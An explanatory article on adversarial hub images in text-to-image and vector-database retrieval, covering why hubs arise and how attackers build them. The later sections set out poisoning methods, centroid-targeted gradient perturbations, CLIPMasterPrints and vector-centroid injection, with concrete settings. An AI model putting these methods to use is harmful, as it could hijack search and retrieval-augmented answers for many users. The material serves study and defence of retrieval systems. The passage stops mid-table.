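# Adversarial hub images in cross-modal retrieval

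## Image search with text queries, and the items it returns too often

Cross-modal retrieval is search in which the query and the results are different kinds of data. For example, a person types a sentence and gets back photographs, sound clips or video. Modern systems use neural networks to turn sentences and pictures into lists of numbers of the same length, then return the pictures whose numbers are closest to the sentence's. In a large collection, some items, called hubs, are close to far more queries than their content warrants. A natural hub is an ordinary photograph that becomes a hub by accident. An adversarial hub is an item that somebody has deliberately altered or constructed to turn up for a very large number of unrelated queries.

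### From a query to a ranked list

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called the input's embedding. A common type of text-to-image search system has two encoders, one for text and one for images. The best-known model of this type is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained both encoders together on a very large collection of captioned images, using a method called contrastive learning. This method adjusts the encoders so that the embeddings of matching images and captions move closer together and those of mismatched pairs move apart. After enough training, a photograph of a car and the word "cars" should have embeddings that are close together in one shared space.

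Suppose the query is "a dog running on a beach". The operator has already put every image in the gallery (the stored collection) through the image encoder and kept the embeddings. The text encoder now produces an embedding q for the query, and for each gallery embedding g the system computes the cosine similarity

cos(q, g) = (q · g) / (‖q‖ ‖g‖),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The system sorts the gallery by this score and returns the k highest items, the top-k results. The ranking depends on the embeddings alone. If an image's embedding makes a small enough angle with the query's, the image ranks high, whatever it shows.

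Even matching images and texts hardly ever score near 1. Researchers attribute this to the modality gap, a separation between the regions that image embeddings and text embeddings occupy. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) used a CLIP model to score ten famous paintings against their own and each other's titles. Matching pairs scored between 0.27 and 0.33, and mismatched pairs between 0.03 and 0.20. Low scores do no harm in ordinary search because only the order counts. The *Mona Lisa* ranks first for its own title with a score of 0.32, since none of the other paintings scores above 0.18.

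### Measuring what a hub does

A gallery of five images can illustrate the measures that researchers use. Four are unaltered photographs, each the right answer to one query, and the fifth is a shoe advert that someone has altered to make it a hub. The scores are invented but within a realistic range.

| Query | Dog | Bus | Fruit | Tennis | Shoe advert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog running on a beach" | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
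| "a red double-decker bus" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| "a bowl of fruit" | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| "a woman playing tennis" | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The hub hit rate at k is the share of queries whose top-k results contain the hub. The advert ranks first for three of the four queries and second for the other, so its hit rate is 75% at k = 1 and 100% at k = 2. Papers usually report this figure as the hub's "R@k", which is easily confused with recall at k, the share of relevant items that appear in the top k, averaged over queries. Here each query has one relevant photograph. Only the fruit bowl ranks first for its query, so recall is 25% at k = 1, but all four relevant photographs appear in the top two, so recall is 100% at k = 2. Median rank is the middle value, over all queries, of the position of the item being measured. It is 1 for the advert and 2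 for the relevant photographs.

The jump in recall from 25% to 100% matters when reading results because a single hub can occupy only one place in each list. It can therefore take first place in almost every list and still leave recall at 10 high.

These figures all average over queries, but finding hubs requires a count for each item. The usual count is the k-occurrence, N_k, which is the number of queries that have the item among their top k results. In the example, N_1 is 3 for the advert, 1 for the fruit bowl and 0 for everything else.

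The mean of these counts does not depend on the encoder or the ranking method. Every query fills exactly k places, so |Q| queries fill k × |Q| places, and the mean count for a gallery of |G| items is k × |Q| / |G|. In the example, the mean is 4/5, or 0.8. Before the advert was added, each of the four photographs ranked first for one query. The advert took first place from the dog, the bus and the tennis player.

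In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) searched 5,000 photographs from the MS COCO collection with 25,000 captions, five for each photograph, so the average image ranked first for 5 captions and in the top ten for 50. With ImageBind, an encoder for six kinds of data, the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102 captions, about twenty times the average.

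### Why some items become natural hubs

In data with many dimensions, a few items typically appear among the nearest neighbours of far more queries than the rest do. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, drew 10,000 random points and counted how many other points had each one among their five nearest neighbours. Every point served as both a query and a gallery item, so the mean count was always 5. In three dimensions the counts stayed around that mean, much as they would if neighbours were chosen at random. In 20 and 100 dimensions the distribution had a long right tail, with a small number of points that were neighbours to very many others. They measured this with skewness, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution. For uniformly distributed points, with ordinary straight-line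 distance, skewness rose from 0.12 in three dimensions to 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. For points from a normal distribution (the bell curve), it rose from 0.12 to 2.06 to 19.21.

Real data follow the pattern more loosely. Across 50 data sets, including texts, gene measurements and handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the number of dimensions and the skewness was 0.62. It rose to 0.80 when Radovanović and colleagues used the intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many directions the data vary in after allowing for features that move together. They also shuffled the values within each feature, which destroys the links between features and so raises the intrinsic dimension. On one set of digits with 216 features but an intrinsic dimension of about 8, shuffling raised the skewness from 0.83 to 5.49.

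The popular points are the ones near the centroid, the average of the whole set. Part of the reason is plain algebra. If c is the centroid of the queries, the average squared distance from an item x to a query q is

E‖x − q‖² = ‖x − c‖² + E‖q − c‖².

The last term is the same for every item, so an item closer to the centroid is closer to the queries on average, in any number of dimensions. In normally distributed data, the typical distance from the centre grows with the square root of the dimension while the spread around that distance stays roughly constant, so nearly all points lie in a thin shell. Radovanović and colleagues proved that a point somewhat inside the shell is closer to other points on average than a typical point is, and that this difference grows with the number of dimensions. In their uniform data, the correlation between a point's count and its distance from the mean was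 −0.02 in three dimensions and −0.87 in 100. Real data tend to form clusters, and the hubs are then near the centres of their own clusters.

A rival explanation attributes hubs to density gradients rather than to high dimension. On this view, hubs appear where data thin out from a crowded region towards a sparse one, or stop at an edge, and high-dimensional data without such a gradient need not have any. *Flattening the Density Gradient for Eliminating Spatial Centrality to Reduce Hubness* (Hara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2016), which Radovanović co-wrote, concluded that hubs need both high dimension and a density gradient. The paper illustrates this with points on a line, each with an arrow to its nearest neighbour. The arrows tend to point inwards if the points thin out away from the middle, and point either way at random if the spacing is uniform. But a point on a line can receive at most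 two arrows, one from each side, so even a steep gradient cannot make a hub. That maximum grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so in high dimensions the inward-pointing arrows can pile up on a few central points.

This combined account seems better, partly because it explains an odd result in the 2010 experiments. Normally distributed points produced strong hubs under straight-line distance but not under cosine distance. Cosine distance ignores length and compares only directions, and the directions of such points are spread evenly over a sphere, with no density gradient and no edge. The embeddings of real captions and photographs are not spread evenly, since some subjects are far more common than others, so this exception does not protect a retriever that ranks by cosine.

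Zhang and colleagues place hubs in central, high-density regions, while Radovanović and colleagues place them in low-density ones. Both descriptions can be right for bell-shaped data. Density per unit of volume is highest at the centre, but so little of the volume is near the centre that hardly any points fall there.

### Why searching across two kinds of data makes it worse

Early evidence on cross-modal hubs predates CLIP and comes from systems that learned a map from one existing vector space to another. In *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014) fitted a linear map from English word vectors to Italian ones, applied it to 1,500 new English words and retrieved the 20 nearest of 200,000 Italian words for each. When they used the true Italian vectors as queries instead, no word appeared in more than 11 lists. With the mapped vectors,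 the most frequent words each appeared in 40 or more lists, and these words were mostly junk, such as dates and misspelt fragments.

Lazaridou, Dinu and Baroni (2015), in *Hubness and Pollution*, also found that some words were returned too often when they mapped pictures to words. They retrieved a list of 20 words for each of 1,000 test pictures from 200,000 candidates, so a word appeared in 0.1 lists on average. The word "smilodon" (a sabre-toothed cat) appeared in 40.

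They attribute the hubs to fitting the map with least-squares regression, whose predictions on the training data never vary more than the true values do. The mapped queries therefore bunch together, and nearby queries share neighbours. When Lazaridou and colleagues switched to a ranking loss, which only requires the right word to score higher than wrong ones by some margin, the share of pictures whose top answer was a hub fell from 55.8% to 21.6%. With the true word vectors as queries, it was 7.8%. The direction of the map also matters. In *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015) proved under a simple model of the data that mapping labels into the space of the examples produces fewer hubs than mapping examples into the space of the labels, and confirmed it on translation and image labelling.

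It is less clear how much of this applies to CLIP. Its encoders learn by comparing matching and mismatched image-text pairs, which resembles the ranking loss more than least squares, so the shrinkage argument does not apply to them directly. They still have natural hubs, and they also have the modality gap.

### From nuisance to attack

All of this work aimed to reduce hubs. To create one deliberately, an attacker needs some control over where an item's embedding lands, which adversarial perturbations provide. A digital image is a table of numbers, usually from 0 to 255, one for each colour channel of each pixel. An attacker who has the encoder can calculate, for each number, whether a slight increase or decrease would bring the embedding closer to a chosen target. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels, the input size of one of the CLIP models that Freiberger and colleagues attacked, has 338,688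 such numbers. Changing many of them slightly, each in the direction that helps, can move the embedding a long way while a person still sees the same picture.

Researchers keep the changes small by limiting how much any single value can change. This limit is called the perturbation bound, written ε (epsilon). If δ is the difference between the altered and the original image, the condition is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 16/255 for images, so a value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136. The bound is a rough proxy for whether a person would still see the same picture, and an attacker who does not mind an odd-looking image can drop it.

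In earlier work on music, Prinz, Flexer and Widmer (2021) used adversarial changes to audio to inflate play counts in a real recommender, and *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) offered a countermeasure for recommenders that compare songs in a high-dimensional space. Freiberger and colleagues applied a similar idea to text-to-image search in July 2023, but they took it from the "master print", a synthetic fingerprint that matches many people's fingers. They attributed their success to the modality gap. One of their images scored higher on each of ten painting titles than the painting with that title.

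In a paper first posted in December 2024, Zhang and colleagues explicitly linked the attack on cross-modal search to hubness. They started from ordinary pictures and sounds and limited how much they changed them. A typical altered image was the top result for more than 21,000 of the 25,000 MS COCO captions.

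## Why one image can outscore the correct match for thousands of queries

With ImageBind, the altered images that Zhang and colleagues built have an average cosine similarity of 0.392 with the MS COCO captions, or an angle of about 67 degrees. That angle is closer to 90 degrees than to 0, but a photograph and its own caption average only 0.311, or about 72 degrees, so the altered image usually ranks higher. An explanation has to cover both how one image can score 0.39 with thousands of different captions and why the correct photographs score so low.

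### The best target is the average query

Suppose the system has scaled every embedding to length 1. Cosine similarity is then simply the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Let q₁, …, qₙ be the query embeddings and c their centroid. An image with embedding g has an average similarity to the queries of

(1/n) Σ g · qᵢ = g · ((1/n) Σ qᵢ) = g · c.

An attacker who wants a high average can therefore ignore the individual queries and consider only c. Since g has length 1, g · c equals ‖c‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the image and the centroid. This is largest when g points in the same direction as c, so no image, altered or not, can average more than ‖c‖.

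That length depends on how similar the queries are to one another. Multiplying out c · c gives the average of qᵢ · qⱼ over all pairs of queries, including each query paired with itself. With 25,000 captions, the self-pairs contribute very little, so ‖c‖² is almost exactly the average similarity between two different captions. If captions pointed evenly in all directions, they would cancel out, c would be close to zero, and no image could score well with all of them. Real captions have a lot in common, so they cancel only partly and c has a sizeable length.

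In ImageBind, the centre of the captions has an average similarity of 0.454 with them, so ‖c‖ is 0.454. Its square, 0.206, should equal the average similarity between captions, but Zhang and colleagues report 0.219. The two values must be equal for any one set of captions, so these figures probably come from different samples. Zhang and colleagues' altered image has an average similarity of 0.392 with the captions, which is 86% of the 0.454 maximum and puts it about 30 degrees from the centre.

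No ordinary caption is likely to be that close to the centre. A typical one is about 63 degrees away, because averaging keeps what the captions share and cancels most of what is particular to each. When Zhang and colleagues aimed at the medoid, the actual query that is most central in the sample, their hubs ranked first for 11.8% of captions, compared with 85.1% when they aimed at the centroid. This is probably because even an image that copied an average caption perfectly would score only about 0.22 with the others. The medoid does better than an average caption, but it still describes something specific. A trimmed centroid (84.0%) and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the queries (85.3%), worked about as well as the centroid.

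### A high average does not guarantee first place

A hub ranks first for a query only if it scores higher than every non-adversarial image for that query. Its average score across queries therefore does not show how many queries it ranks first for.

The hub image with the highest average similarity to a set of captions may not rank first for any of them. Suppose 60 captions about dogs share one embedding, 40 captions about buses share another at right angles to the first, and the best ordinary image for each caption scores 0.85. The centroid of the captions has length √(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.72. A hub in the centroid's direction scores 0.83 with the dog captions and 0.55 with the bus captions. Its average of 0.72 is the highest possible, but it never ranks first because both scores are below 0.85. A hub that copies the dog captions' embedding averages only 0.60 but ranks first for 60 of the 100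 captions.

Zhang and colleagues plot a hypothetical hub at the centroid of the sampled queries and treat its results as an upper limit on both average similarity and the number of queries for which a hub ranks first. Only the limit on average similarity follows from the algebra. The difference between the two measures may be small in their data, since hubs near the centroid rank first for most queries, but it grows when queries fall into separate groups.

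The gap between 0.392 and 0.311 also slightly overstates the hub's advantage. In the unaltered gallery, the correct photograph ranks first for only 48.4% of captions with ImageBind. For the rest, another image in the gallery scores higher, so the average score a hub has to beat is above 0.311. The hub still ranks first for about 85% of captions, but a hub with a smaller margin can lose nearly all its first places. When Zhang and colleagues tested hubs built with other encoders against AudioCLIP and a ResNet version of CLIP, the median rank was about 680 out of 5,000, much better than the 2,500 expected by chance, but the hubs ranked first for only about 0.15% of captions.

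### Why the correct photographs score so little

The modality gap accounts for much of the correct match's low score. *Mind the Gap* (2022), by Liang and colleagues, found that CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space, and that models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences have the same gap. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) uses a common measure of the gap, the distance between the image and text centroids.

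Zhang and colleagues' averages give an estimate of the distance between the image and text centroids in ImageBind. Two random images have an average similarity of 0.292, so the image centroid has a length of about √0.292 = 0.54. Two random texts average 0.206. A random image and a random text average only 0.014, so the two centroids are almost at right angles. The squared distance between them is 0.292 + 0.206 − 2 × 0.014 = 0.47, which makes the distance about 0.69.

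To see what this does to search results, split the score of an image g for a caption q into two parts:

g · q = g · c + g · (q − c).

The first part is the image's score for what all captions share, and the second is its score for what is particular to this caption. For ordinary images the first part averages 0.014, so the second part supplies about 0.297 of the 0.311 average for matching pairs. For a hub, the first part is 0.392 for every caption, and the second part averages exactly zero because the differences q − c cancel over the whole set. The hub's average score therefore comes entirely from what the captions share, and it is still higher than the average for matching pairs.

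For a given query, the shared part adds roughly the same small amount to every honest image's score, so the gap hardly affects how those images rank. This may be why contrastive training leaves the gap in place, though researchers disagree about the cause. *Mind the Gap* points to a cone effect, in which an encoder puts all its outputs in a narrow cone even when its weights are random. Two encoders with different random weights have different cones, and contrastive training then preserves the separation. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports that moving the two groups towards each other increases the training loss. This suggests that training has settled in a local minimum, at least when the temperature is low. The temperature is a setting that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes good matches from bad ones.

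*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation of ideal conditions, without the cone effect or the other suspected causes, in which the gap remained at the end of training. It concludes that contrastive training itself creates the gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reviews other explanations, including mismatched pairs, too little training and biased training data. The account of hubs given here requires only that the gap exists, whatever its cause.

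Searching with an image instead of a sentence largely removes the gap, and hubs do much worse. With ImageBind, they ranked first for about one in twenty bird photographs used as queries. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a similarity high enough to beat ordinary images for a text query may be too low for an image query, because images already resemble each other. This seems right, but the averages they cite do not establish it. If the centroid of the image queries has length 0.54, a hub's average similarity to them could be as high as 0.54, which is more than the 0.454 possible with captions. The difference must therefore come from the score of the best ordinary match. Two photographs of the same bird species are presumably far more similar than a photograph and a sentence, but Zhang and colleagues give no figure for same-species pairs.

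### An experiment that narrowed the gap

If the gap between image and text embeddings helps hubs by keeping the scores of correct matches low, closing it should raise those scores. Using the ImageBind figures, we can roughly estimate the effect of shifting every ordinary image embedding by the same vector so that the image centroid lands on the text centroid. Matching pairs would keep the 0.297 that comes from their specific content and gain 0.206 from the shared centroid, for an average of about 0.50 (slightly more after rescaling to length 1). A hub could still average at most 0.454, so it would lose to the correct photograph on average, though it could still win for some captions.

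Freiberger and colleagues tested this on a CLIP model. They chose 25 categories at random from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and built three images to score highly with all 25 labels. One began as random noise, one came from a search through the outputs of an image generator, and one was a photograph with limited changes. They measured the share of ordinary photographs in those categories that scored lower than each built image.

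To narrow the gap, they calculated the difference between the image and text centroids on ImageNet's training photographs and labels, then moved each group a quarter of that difference towards the other. This halves the distance between the centroids, before any rescaling. They tested the old images on the shifted model and also built new ones for it.

| Starting point | Old image, original model | Old image, narrowed gap | New image, narrowed gap |
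|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 99.92% | 3.20% | 63.20% |
| Image generator | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |
| Photograph | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |

The collapse of the old images is probably in part a side effect of the correction. It moves every image embedding in the direction that brings ordinary photographs closer to the text, and moves the text the other way, so an altered image that is already close to the text overshoots. The new images are a fairer test because the attacker took this shift into account. They still outscored between 39% and 63% of the ordinary photographs, so halving the gap weakened the attack considerably but did not stop it. An image has to outscore every ordinary photograph to rank first, so these percentages are not hit rates.

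The experiment supports the claim that altered images exploit parts of the embedding space that ordinary images leave empty. Another measurement from the same paper also supports it. A person would recognize the original photograph in the altered one, but their embeddings had a cosine similarity of only 0.29. The alteration had moved the photograph's embedding far from where the encoder puts natural images.

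Shifting the embeddings to close the gap may make the model less accurate, but it is unclear by how much. Freiberger and colleagues chose the size of the shift so that the model would keep its original accuracy "as much as possible", but they don't report how much it lost. *Mind the Gap* found that widening the gap can improve a model's results on some classification and fairness tests. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) notes that all but one earlier attempt to remove the gap from trained models made cross-modal performance worse. It also found that the difference between the centroids explains most, but not all, of the gap, so images and texts remain distributed differently even after a shift has aligned their centroids.

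### Hubs without a modality gap

Text search can show the effect of a central position by itself. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked systems in which the queries and stored items are both text and share a single encoder. Their Black-Hole Attack adds vectors near the centre of the stored ones and attaches harmful text to them. The attacker writes these vectors directly into the database, so they don't need to find a passage that the encoder would place there. An attacker who can only upload pictures has a harder task, because they must find a picture that produces the embedding.

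Li and colleagues first measured how far stored vectors of passages from HotpotQA, a question-answering collection, were from their centre. They found almost no vectors near it. When they divided the collection into 100 clusters, they also found almost none near the centre of each cluster.

Their theoretical argument assumes that the stored vectors follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ and total variance m₁ = tr(Σ). The squared distance from a stored vector to the centre is then about m₁, while the squared distance between two stored vectors is about 2m₁, because each deviates from the centre independently. The centre is therefore closer to a stored vector than a typical neighbour is, by a factor of about √2. However, the nearest neighbour is closer than a typical one, and as the database grows, it becomes more likely to be closer than the centre too.

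The theorem says how much growth is safe. Let m₂ = tr(Σ²), and let L be the largest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the variance in the direction where the vectors vary most. For n stored vectors and a permitted failure probability δ, set t₁ = ln(2/δ) and t₂ = ln(2(n − 1)/δ). If

2(m₁ − 2√(m₂t₂)) > (1 − 1/n)(m₁ + 2√(m₂t₁) + 2Lt₁),

then with probability at least 1 − δ a given stored vector is closer to the centre than to any other stored vector. The left side is a lower limit on its squared distance to every other vector, and the right side is an upper limit on its squared distance to the centre. The size of the database enters the left side only through a logarithm, so the condition can survive a great deal of growth if the variance is spread over many dimensions. With values estimated from real embeddings in 768 dimensions and a database of a million vectors, Li and colleagues obtain 1.83 on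 the left and 1.70 on the right.

The effect is weaker in real text than in normally distributed data. Li and colleagues counted how often the centre was closer to a HotpotQA passage than any other passage was. This happened 99% of the time with a small database, but only 39% to 66% of the time with 100,000 vectors, depending on the encoder. Under the theorem, the share should be above 90% even with a million vectors. It is probably lower because real passages form clusters by subject, so many have a close neighbour. When Li and colleagues instead used the centres of small clusters of about 100 vectors, the share stayed above 84% at every database size, or above 74% with cosine distance. Results for queries were similar to those for stored passages.

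When an attacker added malicious vectors equal to 1% of the database and put them all at one global centre, they filled about 30% of the places in the top-10 results. Spreading them over cluster centres raised this to about 80%. In the tests with 100,000 stored vectors and 100 clusters, 1% is 1,000 vectors, or about ten per cluster, just enough to fill a top-10 list. At 0.1%, or about one vector per cluster, the share was between 19% and 31%. On collections of millions of passages, the 1% attack filled between 53% and 77% of the places.

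High dimension also matters. On three older kinds of vector data with 96 to 128 dimensions, the malicious vectors filled only 11% to 26% of the places, although these data also differ from text embeddings in other ways. Ranking by cosine weakens the attack somewhat. With one encoder, the attack filled 81% to 94% of places under cosine and 97% to 99% under straight-line distance. Li and colleagues attribute this to scaling vectors to unit length, which partly removes the advantage of being near the centre.

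The paper considers four levels of access. The attacker may be able to export the whole database, export only part of it, tamper with a public dataset that comes with ready-made embeddings, or use only similar data from elsewhere. Partial access is often enough. With a tenth of the HotpotQA vectors, the attack filled 61.9% of places, though on two other collections the figures were 19% and 26%.

Surprisingly, an attacker using only data from elsewhere can do better than one with the entire database. Li and colleagues clustered public queries and put malicious vectors at the cluster centres. These vectors filled 93% of places on HotpotQA, against 77% for the attacker with the database, and 82% against 64% on a collection of 138 million passages. They did worse on MS MARCO, at 39% against 55%. The derivation for images helps explain the attack's success, because it depends on the centroid of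 the queries and uses the gallery's centre only as a stand-in. Questions and passages evidently occupy somewhat different regions even when one encoder handles both, so text search may have a small offset of its own despite having no gap between images and words.

### How much each explanation accounts for

Centrality explains why a hub can exist and where an attacker should place it. In text, image and sound search alike, it limits how similar a hub can be to the queries on average. Whether the hub ranks first also depends on how well the unaltered items score, and in cross-modal retrieval the modality gap gives the attacker a large advantage. A single altered image ranked first for about 85% of the MS COCO captions, whereas a single text placed at the centre of the queries in text search reached the top ten for about 30% of them.

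That contrast does not measure how much the gap contributes, because the collection sizes, encoders and kinds of query also differed. The text databases held 100,000 items or more and the image gallery held 5,000, and a larger collection has more non-adversarial items competing with the hub for every query. The experiment by Freiberger and colleagues is better evidence because it changed the gap within one model, but it covered 25 labels and only halved the distance.

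The results fit together reasonably well. One image can outscore the correct match for most text queries because the correct images score so little on what those queries share. If they scored higher on it, an attacker would probably need many hubs, each at the centre of its own subject. The text results suggest that using many hubs would work.

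## How a hub image is built

To make an image rank first for many queries, an attacker needs its embedding to lie near the centre of the queries' embeddings. No formula turns an embedding back into pixels, so the published methods search for a suitable image. They start from an image, score it, change it slightly and repeat. The methods differ in the score they try to raise, the image they start from and the changes they allow.

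### Moving a picture towards the average query

Zhang and colleagues start with a sample of queries and an image x that shows whatever the attacker wants people to see, such as an advert. They run the queries through the text encoder, scale each embedding qᵢ to length 1 and take the average:

c = (1/n) Σ qᵢ / ‖qᵢ‖.

The scaling gives every query the same weight, so one with an unusually long embedding cannot pull the average towards itself. The attacker then looks for a change δ to the pixels that turns the image's embedding towards c. If F is the image encoder, the task is to

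maximize cos(F(x + δ), c) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

An image's average similarity to the queries depends only on its similarity to their centroid, so optimizing toward the centroid also optimizes average similarity across the whole sample. Zhang and colleagues present this as needing much less computation than optimizing against every query. For images the saving is probably small, since the query embeddings never change and most of the computation in each step goes into running the image encoder. *MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up the similarities to all the queries, which amounts to the same objective. *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025) also uses a sum. Its attack targets systems that answer questions from screenshots of document pages, so it simultaneously optimizes the image to make the system give a chosen reply.

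The usual way to find δ is projected gradient descent. Each step runs the current image through the encoder and computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the similarity changes with each pixel value. It then moves every value a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the similarity, and pulls back any value that has gone too far:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ cos(F(x + δ), c)), −ε, ε).

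The clipping is the "projection". Suppose a pixel value starts at 120 and the bound is 16. If a step takes it to 137, the clipping returns it to 136, and it stays there until a later gradient points downwards. Another clip keeps every value between 0 and 255. The search takes many small steps because a gradient approximates the encoder's behaviour only near the current image, and the best direction for a pixel can reverse as the others change.

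Zhang and colleagues used 100 random captions, 1,000 steps and a bound of 16/255. They repeated the procedure 100 times, each time starting from a randomly chosen gallery photograph, and the resulting hubs had an average hit rate of 85.1% at k = 1 with ImageBind. The standard deviation was only 3.1 percentage points, so almost any photograph would work as a starting point. The objective does not depend on the gallery, so the attacker does not need to know which other images it contains.

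### Raising the lowest score instead

Freiberger and colleagues call their images CLIPMasterPrints and build them with a different objective. They take a fixed list of captions and try to raise the image's lowest similarity to any of them:

maximize minₖ cos(F(x), qₖ).

At each step, only the caption with the lowest score affects the gradient. When its score rises above another caption's, the gradient depends on that other caption instead, so the scores tend to end up close together. The minimum was chosen over a sum or average to avoid images that match a few captions very well and the rest badly.

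Freiberger and colleagues tried three ways of searching for a hub image. The simplest starts from random noise and follows the gradient for 1,000 steps with no limit on the changes. It gives the best scores, but the result looks like noise. Another starts from an existing picture and runs projected gradient descent for 1,000 steps, limiting changes to 15 on the 0–255 pixel scale. They call this limit larger than usual for such attacks, though Zhang and colleagues later used a slightly looser limit of 16.

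Freiberger and colleagues' remaining method does not need the gradient, so it works for an attacker who can see an encoder's scores but not its weights. It uses an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, which draws a batch of random candidates, scores them, and then shifts and reshapes its sampling distribution to favor the better ones. Searching 338,688 pixel values this way would be impractical, so they searched the compressed representation inside the image generator Stable Diffusion, which describes a picture of the same size with 7,056 numbers. The generator's decoder then turned each candidate into pixels. The search scored 31 candidates in each of 18,000 rounds, or about 558,000 images, to produce one hub.

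They tested all three on the ten paintings described earlier, with the title and artist of each painting as the captions.

| Image | Similarity to the ten captions |
|---|---|
| The matching painting | 0.27–0.33 |
| Hub from free gradient descent | 0.54–0.55 |
| Hub from projected gradient descent | 0.45–0.49 |
| Hub from evolution | 0.32–0.38 |

The free-gradient hub has almost exactly the same score for every title, as expected from an objective that always targets the lowest score. The evolved hub scores only slightly higher than the paintings. For *Las Meninas*, the hub and the painting both score 0.33 to two decimal places. No part of a hub corresponds to a particular painting. When Freiberger and colleagues blurred a patch of 75 by 75 pixels, the score fell by 0.1 to 0.2 wherever they placed the patch.

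The optimization targeted all ten titles, so these results show that the search works, but not how well a hub performs on captions the attacker did not have.

### Captions the attacker did not target

Freiberger and colleagues built hubs for 25 of the 1,000 class labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and scored them against the other 975. On average, the free-gradient hub outscored 87.3% of the photographs in an untargeted class, the projected-gradient hub 88.6% and the evolved hub 74.0%. As in the modality-gap experiment, these figures are not hit rates.

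Researchers suggest that hubs carry over to terms they weren't built for because many ImageNet labels are related in meaning. To test this, they built a hub for half of the narrower terms under each of the nouns "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument", then scored it on the other half. With a few exceptions, the hubs scored only slightly lower on the untargeted terms than on the targeted ones.

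That experiment shows that hubs carry over to related terms, but it included no unrelated terms for comparison. The painting test included an unrelated caption, "Random noise image", that was not among the targets. The paintings scored between 0.12 and 0.18 with it, while the hub made from a recognizable picture scored 0.22. Neither that picture nor the ten titles has much to do with noise, so related meaning probably doesn't explain the difference. More likely, the hub had moved towards what captions in general have in common. The benefit is limited, though, since an actual noise image scored 0.28 with the same caption, higher than all three hubs.

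A hub's scores fall gradually as the number of targets grows. Freiberger and colleagues built ten hubs for each of several target list lengths, up to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The hubs for 25 classes outscored nearly all of the real photographs, and even those for 1,000 classes scored about as well as, or better than, most of them.

### What the mean and the minimum favour

In the example of 60 captions about dogs and 40 about buses, the hub that maximizes the mean scores 0.83 with the dog captions and 0.55 with the bus captions. A hub that maximizes the minimum points halfway between the two groups and scores 0.71 with both. Which hub is retrieved for more captions depends on the score it has to beat.

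| Best ordinary image's score | First places, mean hub | First places, minimum hub |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.65 | 60 | 100 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 0 |

Maximizing the hub's minimum similarity to the captions spreads its similarity evenly across them, which works best when that even level is enough to outrank the ordinary images. If the ordinary images score higher, it is better to ignore some captions and increase the hub's similarity to the rest.

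The two objectives are closer than they look. If the encoder could place an image anywhere, the highest possible minimum would be

max over g of minₖ g · qₖ = min over w of ‖Σ wₖ qₖ‖,

where g and the qₖ have length 1 and the weights wₖ are non-negative and add up to 1. (This holds as long as no choice of weights makes the captions cancel out completely.) The best direction is therefore still that of an average of the captions, but a weighted one. The weights are those that make the average as short as possible, and any caption that already scores above the minimum gets a weight of zero. In the example, the dog and bus groups get half the weight each, whereas the ordinary mean gives them 0.6 and 0.4.

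Unlike the minimum, the mean gives more weight to subjects that come up more often. The mean seems the better choice for an attacker with a random sample of real queries, because common subjects bring more traffic. Under the minimum, a single misspelt or off-topic query in the sample could determine where the hub goes. The minimum suits an attacker who has a short list of terms, such as the names of competing brands, and wants the image to rank first for every one of them.

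These arguments are geometric. Freiberger and colleagues report no comparison with the mean, and Zhang and colleagues report none with the minimum. Neither objective includes the scores of the ordinary images, which the hub must exceed to rank first.

### Why 100 sample queries are enough

When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of sampled captions, the hit rate at k = 1 rose until about 100 captions, or 0.4% of the 25,000 in the test, and then levelled off near 85%.

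They attribute this to how compact the caption embeddings are, and a short calculation supports them. The centroid of a random sample misses the true centroid c by an error whose squared length averages (1 − ‖c‖²)/n. The cosine between the two centroids is therefore about

‖c‖ / √(‖c‖² + (1 − ‖c‖²)/n).

With ImageBind's value of 0.454 for ‖c‖, this gives 0.45 for one caption, 0.85 for ten, 0.98 for 100 and 0.998 for 1,000. A hub that pointed exactly at the centroid of 100 captions would therefore get 98% of the highest possible average similarity. The hubs that Zhang and colleagues built reached 86% of that maximum. With 100 captions, the main obstacle is getting the image's embedding to the target, and a more accurate target would hardly help.

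Whether 100 queries are enough depends on how alike the queries are, and MS COCO captions are all one-sentence descriptions of everyday photographs. If two random queries had an average similarity of 0.04 instead of about 0.21, a sample of 100 would give a cosine of 0.90, and a larger sample would be worth using. The calculation also assumes that the sample comes from the same source as the queries the hub will be compared with.

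### How much the pixels have to change

Zhang and colleagues also varied the perturbation bound, again with ImageBind and MS COCO.

| Bound | Hit rate at k = 1 | Standard deviation | Hit rate at k = 10 |
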